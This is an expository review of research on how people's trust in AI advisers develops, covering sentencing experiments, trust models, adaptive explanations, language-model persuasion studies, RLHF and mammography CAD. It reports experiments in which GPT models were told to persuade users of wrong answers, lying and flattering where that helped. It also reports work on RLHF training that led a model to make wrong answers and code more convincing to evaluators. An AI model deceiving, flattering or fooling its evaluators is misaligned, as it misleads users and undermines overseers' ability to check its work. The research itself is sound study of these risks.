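Even with complete records, over-reliance on a good aid takes a long time to measure. In the worked example, only 15 of the 100 decisions show whether the user resists wrong advice. Her score of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.20 to 0.64, so a researcher could easily miss a large change from one month to the next. If the aid improves until only 5 in 100 decisions show this, the researcher needs three times as many decisions for the same precision.

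## Twenty sentencing decisions: how reliance changes with repeated use

People form an opinion of an aid as they use it over many cases, and that opinion affects how they respond to its next recommendation. Patricia Kahr and her colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology studied this process in a series of experiments on sentencing. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), participants estimated the jail time in 20 criminal cases with advice from a simulated AI system. The advice was either accurate or inaccurate, and the system explained it in either a human-like or a more abstract way. Each participant saw only one of the four combinations.

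Participants with the accurate system trusted it significantly more. Their trust grew over the 20 cases, and their reliance didn't decline. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) describe the same design in *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice*, with participants estimating each sentence before and after seeing the advice. Participants trusted and relied on the accurate system more, and a replication gave similar results.

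People can notice poor sentencing advice without being told what sentence a court imposed. A participant who thinks a burglary deserves 20 months will find advice of 24 months reasonable and advice of 90 months absurd. So the difference between the groups shows that people could tell good advice from poor, but not that they need to see outcomes to do so.

Trust in the accurate system grew while reliance stayed about the same. These results are compatible because a longer record can make someone surer of her opinion without changing it. If she decides after five cases that the advice deserves a weight of 0.75, and fifteen more cases confirm this, she should be more confident in that weight, but it should still be 0.75.

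The human-like explanations increased reliance only when the system was accurate. This widened the gap between reliance on good and poor advice, so the explanations seem to have improved resolution. Perhaps they make it easier to see whether the proposed sentence follows from the facts of the case.

Kahr and colleagues also found that trust in earlier cases correlated with trust in later ones, and that trust and reliance each predicted the other. They interpret this as trust and reliance influencing each other, which is plausible. But stable differences between people could produce some of the same correlations. Someone who likes machines may give high trust ratings in both the third case and the twelfth, whatever happens in between.

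### One error, early or late

Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, tested whether the timing of an error by an otherwise good system affects trust and reliance. They asked 208 participants to evaluate 14 legal cases before and after receiving advice. Trust fell significantly after both early and late errors and recovered quickly. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it recovered too. Kahr and colleagues interpret this to mean that people who have seen a system perform well become more tolerant of an occasional error.

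Trust can fall without a change in reliance if people change their behaviour only when trust crosses a threshold. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) built this idea into a model of driving automation, which they fitted to data from 16 participants. In the model, trust, perceived risk and mental workload change gradually, while reliance switches when they meet threshold conditions. For example, a late error might lower trust from 9 to 7 out of 10, and an early one from 7 to 5. If a person stops relying on the system when her trust is below 6, only the early error will make her stop.

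Other studies have found that late errors damage trust more. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot experiment in which a failure at the end of a task lowered trust more than an earlier one, and another in which severe errors did more harm at the start. In the paper's own study, 364 participants each saw an AI system classify 14 images. The system either made no errors or raised one false alarm, which came first, last or at a random point in between. Both the timing and the severity of the false alarm affected trust. Freel and colleagues warn that designers could raise trust, deliberately or not, by having a system's outputs end well.

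Some of the disagreement may come from when researchers ask about trust. Freel and colleagues' participants rated their trust once, after the last image. Those who saw an error in the first image then saw 13 correct classifications before giving their rating, while those who saw an error in the last image had no chance to regain trust. A single rating at the end can therefore make late errors look more damaging than early ones, even if an early error causes a bigger drop in trust at the time.

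Kahr's dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), combines the sentencing experiments with longer-term studies. In one, participants planned deliveries in four sessions over two weeks while the AI system's performance changed. Across the studies, some early experiences anchored people's behaviour, which made them rely too much or too little on the system for a time. People also tolerated a system's errors better as they became more familiar with it. Kahr points out that it may not always be appropriate for trust to recover after errors, since the system may have become worse.

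*Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) draws on interviews with logistics experts, including truck drivers, about their long-term work with an AI planning system. The dissertation concludes that performance is a key influence on trust and reliance, but social and ethical considerations matter too. A driver might distrust a planner that produces efficient routes if she thinks it assigns the unpleasant ones unfairly.

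### Trust as a running count

Yaohui Guo and Jessie Yang proposed a simple model of how trust builds up, originally for people working with robots. In their model, a person's trust is the mean of a Beta distribution, which can describe uncertain beliefs about how often something succeeds. Two numbers, α and β, define the distribution, and its mean is:

trust = α / (α + β)

Every success the person perceives adds to α, and every failure adds to β. The full model gives successes and failures different weights, which vary from person to person. If both weights are 1, α and β are counts, and their starting values represent what the person expected before using the aid. Someone who starts at Beta(8, 2) has a trust of 0.80, as if she had already seen eight successes and two failures.

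This model explains why an early error reduces trust more than a later one. If the first case is a failure, her trust falls from 0.80 to 8/11, or 0.73. If she sees ten successes first, her trust rises to 18/20, or 0.90, and a failure then lowers it only to 18/21, or 0.86.

But the model doesn't fit how people recover. To bring trust back to its level before a failure, the number of successes she needs is:

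successes needed = trust / (1 − trust)

She needs four successes to get back to 0.80, but nine to get back to 0.90. Kahr and colleagues found the opposite, that people recovered more quickly from late errors. People may dismiss an error after a good run as a fluke, whereas the model gives it full weight.

The formula helps explain why trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover in the simulated space capsule, while about three correct recommendations offset an error in the picture-recognition experiment. It would predict these numbers if users thought the capsule's diagnostic aid was right about 95% of the time and the picture-recognition aid about 75%.

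The model only counts successes and failures, so their order doesn't affect the final level of trust. In Freel and colleagues' study, timing did matter, so people probably give recent cases extra weight. We could add this to the model by shrinking both counts slightly before each new case.

Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, instead treat trust as a hidden state that can change suddenly, and their model has three of these states. After each decision, the feedback and the next task determine how likely a person is to move to another state, and her state affects whether she accepts the next recommendation. They tested the model on 245 people who predicted whether others earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was right in 15 of 20 cases, and participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

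The hidden-state model predicted people's choices better than the Beta model, in which people estimate the system's accuracy from its record, give recent cases more weight, and compare the expected benefits of accepting and rejecting its advice. So a running estimate of accuracy doesn't fully explain people's choices, even when they see every outcome. The Beta model is still useful for working out what happens when people don't see every outcome.

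### When most errors go unnoticed

Suppose an aid is right in a share a of cases, and the user notices a share d of its errors. If she counts everything else as a success, the accuracy she perceives will tend towards:

perceived accuracy = 1 − (1 − a)d

If an aid is right 70% of the time and a user notices one in five of its errors, she will eventually perceive its accuracy as 1 − 0.3 × 0.2, or 94%. The table shows how her expected trust changes if she starts at Beta(8, 2). The figures are illustrative and do not come from real users.

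| Cases so far | Trust if she sees every error | Trust if she notices one error in five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

Both users trusted the aid too much at first. Experience corrected this for the first user and made it worse for the second. If the second user is right 80% of the time on her own, she should ignore the aid, but after 50 cases she thinks it is much more accurate than she is. She would have to notice at least two-thirds of its errors to judge its accuracy to be 80% or lower.

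A long record also makes trust slow to change. After 50 cases, the second user is at about Beta(55, 5). If the aid's accuracy then falls to 50% and she sees every error from then on, her trust will still be about 0.81 after 20 more cases. Someone who started at Beta(8, 2) and saw the same 20 cases would be at 0.60. This may be how familiarity makes people tolerate errors, even ones that should worry them.

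The share of errors that a user notices probably isn't constant either. Several of the earlier experiments showed that people check less when they trust more. If growing trust cuts the share of errors she notices from 20% to 10%, the accuracy she perceives will tend towards 97% instead of 94%. Zhang reports in a doctoral thesis that people are particularly prone to over-rely on AI recommendations in difficult decisions and after repeated interactions. The model would predict both effects if errors are also harder to notice in difficult decisions.

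The most doubtful assumption is that people count every unnoticed error as a success. A more careful user might count only the cases where she found out whether the advice was right. If she learns this for a share c of the correct advice and a share d of the errors, the accuracy she perceives will tend towards:

perceived accuracy = ac / (ac + (1 − a)d)

When c and d are equal, this comes to a, so she still learns the aid's true accuracy, but more slowly. But errors often attract more attention than successes. For example, a patient may come back after a wrong diagnosis but not after a correct one. If she confirms 5% of the correct advice and notices 20% of the errors, she will think that an aid that is right 70% of the time is right only 37% of the time. So hidden outcomes can also cause under-reliance, depending on what people assume about the cases they can't judge.

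### Judging unfamiliar cases by familiar ones

Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, tested what people assume about advice they can't check. Their 300 participants saw an AI system classify either shapes or animals and said whether they thought it was right. Some items were familiar, such as circles and cats. Others were invented shapes or obscure animals such as the perentie, a large lizard. Participants received no feedback, so they could spot errors only on the familiar items.

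The system's accuracy was high in the first phase, low in the second and high again in the third. As people saw it make more errors on familiar items, they also agreed with it less on unfamiliar ones. So they judged the system by the cases they understood and applied that judgment to the rest, rather than simply treating advice they couldn't check as correct.

This is sensible if a system's accuracy on easy cases resembles its accuracy on difficult ones. But if it is right on 95% of familiar items and 60% of unfamiliar ones, a user who generalises like this will trust it far too much on the unfamiliar items, where she depends on it. She may instead trust a program too little if it fails on something people find easy but does well on what they find hard, like the aids that missed obvious soldiers. Pareek and colleagues acknowledge that the habit can produce unwarranted trust or distrust.

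In the third phase, better accuracy alone only partly restored trust. For some participants, the system also offered an apology, a denial, a promise to do better, or an announcement that its underlying model had been updated. The announcement worked best and raised trust above its original level. Denial was less effective than saying nothing. It makes sense to discard the old record from the running count if the software has really changed. But the system performed equally well in every group, so its performance can't explain why the announcement left people more trusting than they were at the start.

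### Giving up on a good aid

A user who stops consulting an aid gets no more evidence about how good its advice is. In 2001, Denrell and March named this problem the "hot stove" effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones as well.

Suppose a user is right 70% of the time on her own and has an aid that is right 80% of the time. Her trust in the aid starts at Beta(8, 2), she sees every outcome, and she stops using the aid if her trust falls below 0.70. Two errors in the first three cases are enough to make her stop. About 22% of such users will stop within 20 cases, and two-thirds of those who stop will do so within the first six, although all of them would do better to keep using the aid.

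When outcomes are visible and people are free to stop using an aid, the average user will trust a good aid too little. Users whose aid happens to do unusually badly at first stop using it before its record can improve, while those whose aid does unusually well keep using it, and later errors bring their trust back down.

If users notice only one error in five, however, fewer than 1% of them will give up the same aid within 20 cases. They keep using a good aid because they miss most of its errors, so they would keep using a poor one too.

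The hot stove effect depends on the user no longer seeing the advice. In the sentencing experiments, the next recommendation appeared whether or not the participant had followed the last one, which may be one reason reliance recovered. A doctor who switches off a diagnostic program stops seeing its diagnoses. If her hospital kept the program running in the background and later compared its diagnoses with the final ones, she could find out whether she had switched it off too soon. People who abandon a forecasting algorithm after seeing it err could likewise compare its old forecasts with the outcomes.

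### Explanations and pauses that depend on trust

If trust drifts too high or too low, an aid might try to compensate. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this with online participants who answered science questions and with doctors who diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems, first answering alone and then seeing the AI system's answer and stated confidence. They then gave a final answer, learned the correct one, and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10.

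When participants initially disagreed with the system, those with higher trust switched to its answer more often. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The correlation between trust and switching was 0.80 to 0.95, but it was calculated from average switching at each level of trust, so it is weak evidence of how well we could predict one person's decision. The analysis also combined different people, so some of the doctors with high trust may have been less sure of their own diagnoses.

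The researchers then had the system respond to each participant's last trust rating. When the rating was below 5, the system added a few sentences supporting its answer, and participants had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. When the rating was above 8, the system gave a reason or two why its answer might be wrong.

When trust was low, the supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31% and improved accuracy by 10% to 19%. When trust was high, the counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. Explanations helped less when the system gave them every time, and supporting explanations then made the doctors less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that constant explanations exposed people to too many misleading ones.

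A pause can reduce inappropriate reliance even without an explanation. In the science task, a ten-second wait before deciding did so when people's trust was high. But when their trust was low, showing a message for ten seconds before the AI's answer, saying that the AI was thinking, didn't help. The message was also untrue, since the system did no extra processing.

Explanations also helped when Srinivasan and Thomason replaced the simulated system with a small language model, Llama 3.1. When trust was low, participants rejected 44% of its correct answers, compared with 65% in a group without the adaptive explanations. When trust was high, they accepted 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 56%. These comparisons are imperfect because the explanations may also have changed when people's trust became low or high, so the two groups' moments of low trust might have involved different kinds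 of people or problems.

To use this method outside an experiment, a system would need to estimate its user's trust without asking after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to do this using the outcomes of earlier problems. The system's accuracy over the last five problems correlated with reported trust at 0.35, a running average of its successes and failures at 0.43, and the best method at 0.51. None of the methods reliably detected moments of low or high trust. They resemble the Beta model, which would probably also predict a particular person's trust poorly.

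Participants in these experiments learned the correct answer after every problem, which, as Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge, doesn't happen in most real settings. Without that feedback, a user's trust might rise to 0.92 for an aid that is right 70% of the time, as in the illustration. The system would then give her counter-explanations, which could help her. But it would also give them to a user who rates her trust at 9 because her aid is right 92% of the time, and she might then reject good advice. To avoid this, the designers would need to know how accurate the aid is as well as how much each user trusts it.

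## Conversations with a language model that is always wrong

Participants in the sentencing experiments read a recommendation and a short explanation. People who consult a chatbot can also question it and raise objections. This might make errors easier to catch, because questioning can expose the flaws in a bad argument, but it might also make them harder to catch, because a chatbot can produce a plausible reply to almost any objection.

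In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with large language models. They varied how often the model argued for the right answer and whether participants learned what that answer was.

### Four conversations and a final question

In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked what happens to the water level in a swimming pool when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and drops it in the pool. (It falls, because the rock displaces more water while the canoe is carrying it.) The students got 49% of the questions right, about the same as guessing.

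Each student then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. The adviser was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. For each question, the researchers assigned the adviser an answer and instructed it to persuade the student of it, lying if that helped. The students knew only that the adviser might not always be correct.

The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer in all four, a mixed adviser in two, and an unhelpful adviser in none. The four questions were ones the student had answered very confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly.

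In the final conversation, the adviser always argued against the student's first answer to a question she had been unsure about. Its answer was right for about half the students, whatever its earlier record, so the final question measured how much influence the adviser had gained from that record.

Students learned the correct answer after every conversation. On the final question, 95% of those with the helpful adviser adopted its answer, compared with 80% for the mixed adviser and 61% for the unhelpful one. The difference between the helpful and unhelpful advisers was clear, but the mixed adviser's figure could differ from either of the others by chance.

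Following an adviser that has been wrong four times out of four can be reasonable for a student who trusted it enough at the start. Suppose she starts with as much trust as someone who has seen it succeed eight times and fail twice. In the simple counting model, four more failures lower her trust from 80% to 8/14, or 57%. On the final question, students' average confidence was 21% on a scale where zero meant complete uncertainty, which corresponds to about a 60% chance of being right. A student with these two estimates has little reason to prefer either answer.

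If a user thinks an adviser always lies, she should do the opposite of what it recommends on two-choice questions, because it is always wrong. An ignorant adviser is still right about half the time on such questions. The students couldn't tell which kind they had. They rated the unhelpful adviser 5.7 out of 7 for being mistaken and 5.9 for deliberately misleading them.

Four outcomes changed how much the students relied on the adviser, whereas feedback on 120 jurors had done little to change how people used a formula. But the adviser's record was much more extreme. An adviser that is right 80% of the time would get all four answers wrong only about once in 600 sets of four.

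### The same adviser without feedback

In the second experiment, 128 other students went through the same procedure without learning the correct answers. On the final question, they were about as likely to adopt the unhelpful adviser's answer (89%) as the helpful adviser's (90%) or the mixed adviser's (88%), even though the unhelpful adviser had argued for four wrong answers.

These figures are close to the 95% for the helpful adviser in the first experiment, so feedback seems to have lowered reliance on bad advisers but had little effect on reliance on good ones.

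The researchers had run these two experiments at different times and used a final question on which students were easy to persuade. The third experiment, with 420 students, fixed both problems. The researchers randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not, and each student's final question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence. Students' confidence in these answers averaged 95%, while the adviser always argued for the wrong answer.

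Half the students had conversations as before. The others saw only a one-line hint that gave the adviser's answer without any argument. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer on the final question.

| Form of advice | Helpful adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
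| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the unhelpful adviser was slightly more persuasive in conversation than the helpful one, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Only 97 students were in those two groups, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit of a good record. It did show that the record mattered much more when students received feedback.

The 67% who followed the helpful adviser gave up a correct answer they were almost sure of. They relied on the adviser too much on this question, but they had good reason to listen to it. It had just been right four times out of four, and across the experiments, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The researchers had picked a question on which listening to the adviser would lead to a wrong answer. Feedback taught students which adviser deserved trust, and this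 made those with the helpful adviser easier to mislead when it argued for a wrong answer.

### Hints and human advisers

Overall, conversations persuaded 42% of students, compared with 17% for hints, possibly because students come to trust an adviser they have talked to. If so, a good record should help an adviser more in conversation than when it gives hints.

The evidence that the helpful record had a larger effect in conversation than with hints is weak. With feedback, that record multiplied the odds of persuasion by about 7.6 in conversation and 5.2 with hints, but this difference could be due to chance. Changes in students' confidence also suggested a larger benefit in conversation, but the result only just reached statistical significance. Students may simply have learned whether the adviser's answers tended to be right, as they would with any other cue.

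The fourth experiment compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisers. Its participants were American adults recruited online, 263 of whom received advice, always with feedback. The human advisers were other participants, whom the researchers also told which answers to argue for. Across all conversations, the people receiving advice ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time.

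On the final question, 90% of participants adopted the answer of a helpful model and 55% adopted the answer of a mixed one. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants therefore distinguished between good and bad records when the adviser was a language model, but not clearly when it was a person.

This doesn't show that people trust machines more than human experts. The human advisers were strangers who knew no more about the questions than the people they advised, and they argued against their own first answer about half the time. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. For example, one said that helium lets a balloon defy gravity. Someone who hears a poor explanation for a right answer may reasonably doubt that the adviser will be right next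 time.

Participants also didn't know whether their adviser was a person. Of those who talked to the model, 94% guessed that it was an AI system, but 53% of those who talked to a human guessed the same about their adviser. The experiment therefore compared two kinds of conversation more than it compared attitudes towards machines and people.

### Trust that starts high

Participants in the fourth experiment had no track record for the model in their first conversation, but when it disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 83% of the time. After four conversations with a helpful model, the figure was 90%, which was not significantly higher. Reliance on the mixed model fell. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and that experience mostly reduces it.

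This fits the earlier finding that students expected a soldier-detecting aid to make very few errors. But a good record may have helped somewhat. The model argued for a true answer in about 80% of the first conversations used for the comparison and in half of the final ones. When the researchers compared the final conversations with first ones in which half the answers were true, persuasion rose from 74% to 90%. When they corrected for the difference in the share of true answers in another way, the increase was uncertain.

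High initial trust may be reasonable, because the students did no better than chance on these questions and a chatbot that nobody has told to lie would probably do better. The problem is that, without feedback, the students kept relying heavily on a bad adviser.

How far this extends to ordinary use is less certain. The participants who received no feedback were all students with no financial reason to be accurate, and all five short conversations took place in one session. Someone who uses the same chatbot hundreds of times over several months might learn more about it or stop paying attention.

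The advisers also differed from a normal chatbot, which isn't wrong on every question and may hedge or correct itself when a user objects. They had instructions to persuade, and they always disagreed with the user on the final question. This partly explains why confidence moved by as much as 48 percentage points, compared with 5 to 15 points in typical studies of persuasion by language models.

### How people judge an adviser without feedback

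Jones and colleagues had expected people to distinguish good from bad advisers even without feedback, because people had done so with human advisers in two earlier studies. People did something similar with AI systems in the sentencing experiments and in the experiment with familiar and unfamiliar shapes and animals.

In the experiments in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000), people estimated the dates of historical events and received an adviser's estimate with a range of years around it. Jones and colleagues describe three cues that people could have used. A very wide range suggests that the adviser doesn't know, as does a wild estimate, such as 1450 for the signing of the US Constitution. A close estimate, such as 1778, may fit what the person half remembers and so make the adviser seem competent.

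Two-choice questions remove most of this information. Suppose two advisers are asked whether the Constitution, which was signed in 1787, was signed before or after 1780. One thinks it was signed in 1450 and the other thinks 1778, so both answer "before". Their answers are equally wrong, although the second adviser knows much more.

Pescetelli and Yeung (2021), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested a cue that works when there are only two choices. They proposed that people judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them, and give more weight to agreement on answers they are confident about.

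Suppose a woman is sure of half her answers, and right on 95% of those, but guesses the rest. An adviser that is right 90% of the time will agree with 86% of the answers she is sure of, while one that is right 60% of the time will agree with 59%. Both will agree with half of her guesses. The advisers' rates of agreement with her therefore differ by 27 percentage points if she counts only the answers she is sure of, but by less than 14 if she counts them all.

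Jones and colleagues blocked this cue. In the first four conversations, every adviser agreed with two of the student's answers and disagreed with the other two. The helpful adviser agreed with the two that were right, and the unhelpful adviser agreed with the two that were wrong. Because the student had been confident about all four, the two advisers would have seemed equally good to her.

Agreement would have been a weak cue even without this balancing. Students were right 49% of the time, so an adviser that was always right would have agreed with 49% of their answers, and one that was always wrong with 51%. Among answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, the figures would have been about 55% and 45%.

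A user who knows the subject better can detect bad advice much more easily. If she is right on 95% of the answers she is sure of, an adviser that is always wrong will contradict her on almost all of them. The results without feedback therefore apply best to people asking about things they don't understand. Much of what people ask chatbots is of this kind, but an experienced programmer who asks about her own code may well notice that the advice is bad.

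### Resisting a false claim but not the adviser

Students had some ability to detect false claims. In the first conversations of the first two experiments, advisers who disagreed with the student succeeded 84% of the time when arguing for the truth and 57% when arguing for a falsehood. Students had no earlier experience with the adviser that could explain this difference. In the third experiment's first conversations without feedback, however, the rates were 65% and 59%, a difference that could be due to chance.

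Across all four experiments, this advantage for the truth depended on how confident people were in their first answer. The researchers estimated it at about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident and 17 points for people who were 90% confident. The advantage came mainly from people who were confident and right, because they became much harder to persuade.

Conversation also seems to have helped. Bare hints showed no similar advantage for true answers, so the arguments may have exposed some of the false ones. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day ten. The answer is day nine. When the researchers assigned the language model the answer "day five", it conceded the point in 54% of conversations. This was a rare claim that anyone could check with simple arithmetic.

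Students without feedback resisted more of the unhelpful adviser's claims in the first four conversations but followed it just as often on the final question. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Another possible explanation is the balanced design, in which the unhelpful adviser also agreed with each student twice when she was confidently wrong. She probably counted those cases in its favour.

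In the second experiment, students rated how often the adviser had been wrong at 3.0 out of 7 for the helpful adviser and 4.0 for both the mixed and the unhelpful ones. This difference had no visible effect on their final answers, so some students may have noticed more than their choices suggest.

### Confident wording

Studies cited in *Trust is a two way street* found that people also take an adviser's confidence as a sign of accuracy, even though the two are only weakly related and advisers may exaggerate their confidence to gain influence. When an adviser is asked when something happened, a wide range of dates can show how little they know, but a language model can word a guess and a well-supported answer in the same way.

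Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information about a model's confidence is hidden from people who read its answers. Before a model answers, it calculates a probability for each possible continuation of the text, and the researchers used these probabilities to measure its confidence. Participants saw only the question, the answer and the model's explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

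The researchers first compared confidence with accuracy using expected calibration error. They grouped answers by stated confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a participant states 90% confidence in 30 answers, of which 18 are right, and 60% confidence in 10 answers, of which 5 are right. The gaps are 30 and 10 percentage points, so her calibration error is 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 10, or 25 points.

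This error was much higher for participants than for the models. On multiple-choice questions, participants generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. The choice of questions may partly explain this overestimate. The researchers included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who expected the models' usual accuracy would have overestimated them.

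Another measure avoids this problem by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence gave 75% to 78%, but participants' estimates gave 59% to 60%. In the terms used for trust, participants' resolution was poor. The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached participants.

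In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the models' explanations and opened them with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants responded strongly to these phrases. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, participants' calibration and resolution were better, but generally still worse than the model's own. This selection only simulated a model whose wording always matches its confidence, because each participant had seen wording that was often unrelated to it. People who saw matching wording every time might learn to use it better.

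Better estimates did not make participants' own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help someone who has no better one, though outside an experiment they could look up the question or ask an expert.

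Jones and colleagues also looked for wording associated with successful persuasion. Participants were more likely to end up agreeing with the model when it flattered them in its opening message. This is only a correlation, and flattery can't be essential, because GPT-5 was still very persuasive even though it flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions. Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but those who claimed expertise in the subject were not.

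### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. If raters can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, this training can reward both.

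Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with questions about long passages and with programming problems. For the reading questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge whether a model's answer was right, and could consult the passage. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

Training raised the share of answers that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but accuracy barely improved. With one reward model for the reading questions, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65%. After training, they misjudged 58.5% of all answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing. With another reward model, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 47% to 70%, and for programs it rose from 30% to 48%.

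Training removed the usual warning signs from the model's wrong answers. Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, or invented irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Its programs were harder to read and often passed all the simple tests that evaluators wrote but failed more thorough ones.

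Later work has weakened this finding. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training program had cut most of the passages short. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the language model had too little text to work out the right answer. The reward model never received the passage. Neither model could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones, so training could improve little except how convincing the answers sounded.

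When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, used a newer model and had it reason before answering, training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the earlier pattern of the reward model's scores rising while accuracy fell did not recur. The missing text therefore explains much of the result, but not all.

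Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply published in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They point out that training software commonly cuts off long texts and human raters often can't check long documents either. These points make the experiment relevant to advice that nobody can verify, but they don't show how often normal training has the same effect. The programming result may be more robust, since Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if the faults they found explained most of it.

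Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so they can't say whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. A model could become more accurate while its wrong answers became more convincing. Suppose training raises its accuracy from 50% to 72%, and the share of its wrong answers that people accept from 47% to 70%. The share of all answers that are wrong and accepted would then fall from 23.5% to 19.6%. People would get better advice overall, but they would notice a smaller share of the model's errors, and a user who judged the model by the errors she caught would overestimate it.

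## Medical image reading: reliance over months and years

A radiologist who checks mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) for cancer may wait two years to learn whether she should have trusted the software that marked an image, and often she never learns. Students who argued with a language model could find out within minutes whether it had been right.

How much the radiologist learns about the software's accuracy depends on whether she recalls the woman for further tests. If she acts on a mark and recalls her, a biopsy can show within weeks whether the mark was a false alarm. If she dismisses the mark, the woman goes home. Most of these women are healthy, and nobody mentions the mark again. But if one of them has cancer, it may appear as an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. Often another clinician makes the diagnosis, and the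 radiologist hears about it only if someone finds the old images and tells her. The same is true if the software marks nothing and she agrees.

Even after a woman is known to have cancer, the radiologist who read her mammogram may not learn who was wrong. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, studied the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers. Two experienced radiologists judged whether each image was clear, showed minimal signs, or contained a cancer that the original readers had missed. Whether a cancer was missed is therefore partly a matter of opinion.

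### Marks on most American mammograms

Computer-aided detection, or CAD, is an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to judge. American regulators approved it in 1998, but in 2001 radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans, began paying more for it in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

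Early laboratory tests gave some reason for optimism. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes one in which 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 earlier mammograms of women who later had interval cancers. With CAD they identified the cancer in 42% of readings, up from 32%, but they also recalled 24% of the women without cancer, up from 17%. About a quarter of the test cases were cancers, compared with about five in a thousand in ordinary screening, where false alarms therefore matter far more.

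*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* recounts how enthusiasm for CAD faded after studies of ordinary practice. Fenton and colleagues (2007) examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which introduced CAD during the study. At those seven, specificity, the share of women without cancer who got a clear result, fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about 20%. Sensitivity, the share of cancers the radiologists caught, rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the increase could easily be due to chance, and the number of cancers found per thousand mammograms hardly changed.

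These radiologists were new to the software and used an early version of it. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues dealt with both objections in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015), which studied 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, specificity was practically the same, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per thousand mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference. Radiologists did find slightly more cancers that had not yet spread beyond the milk ducts when they used CAD, but some of these might never have caused harm.

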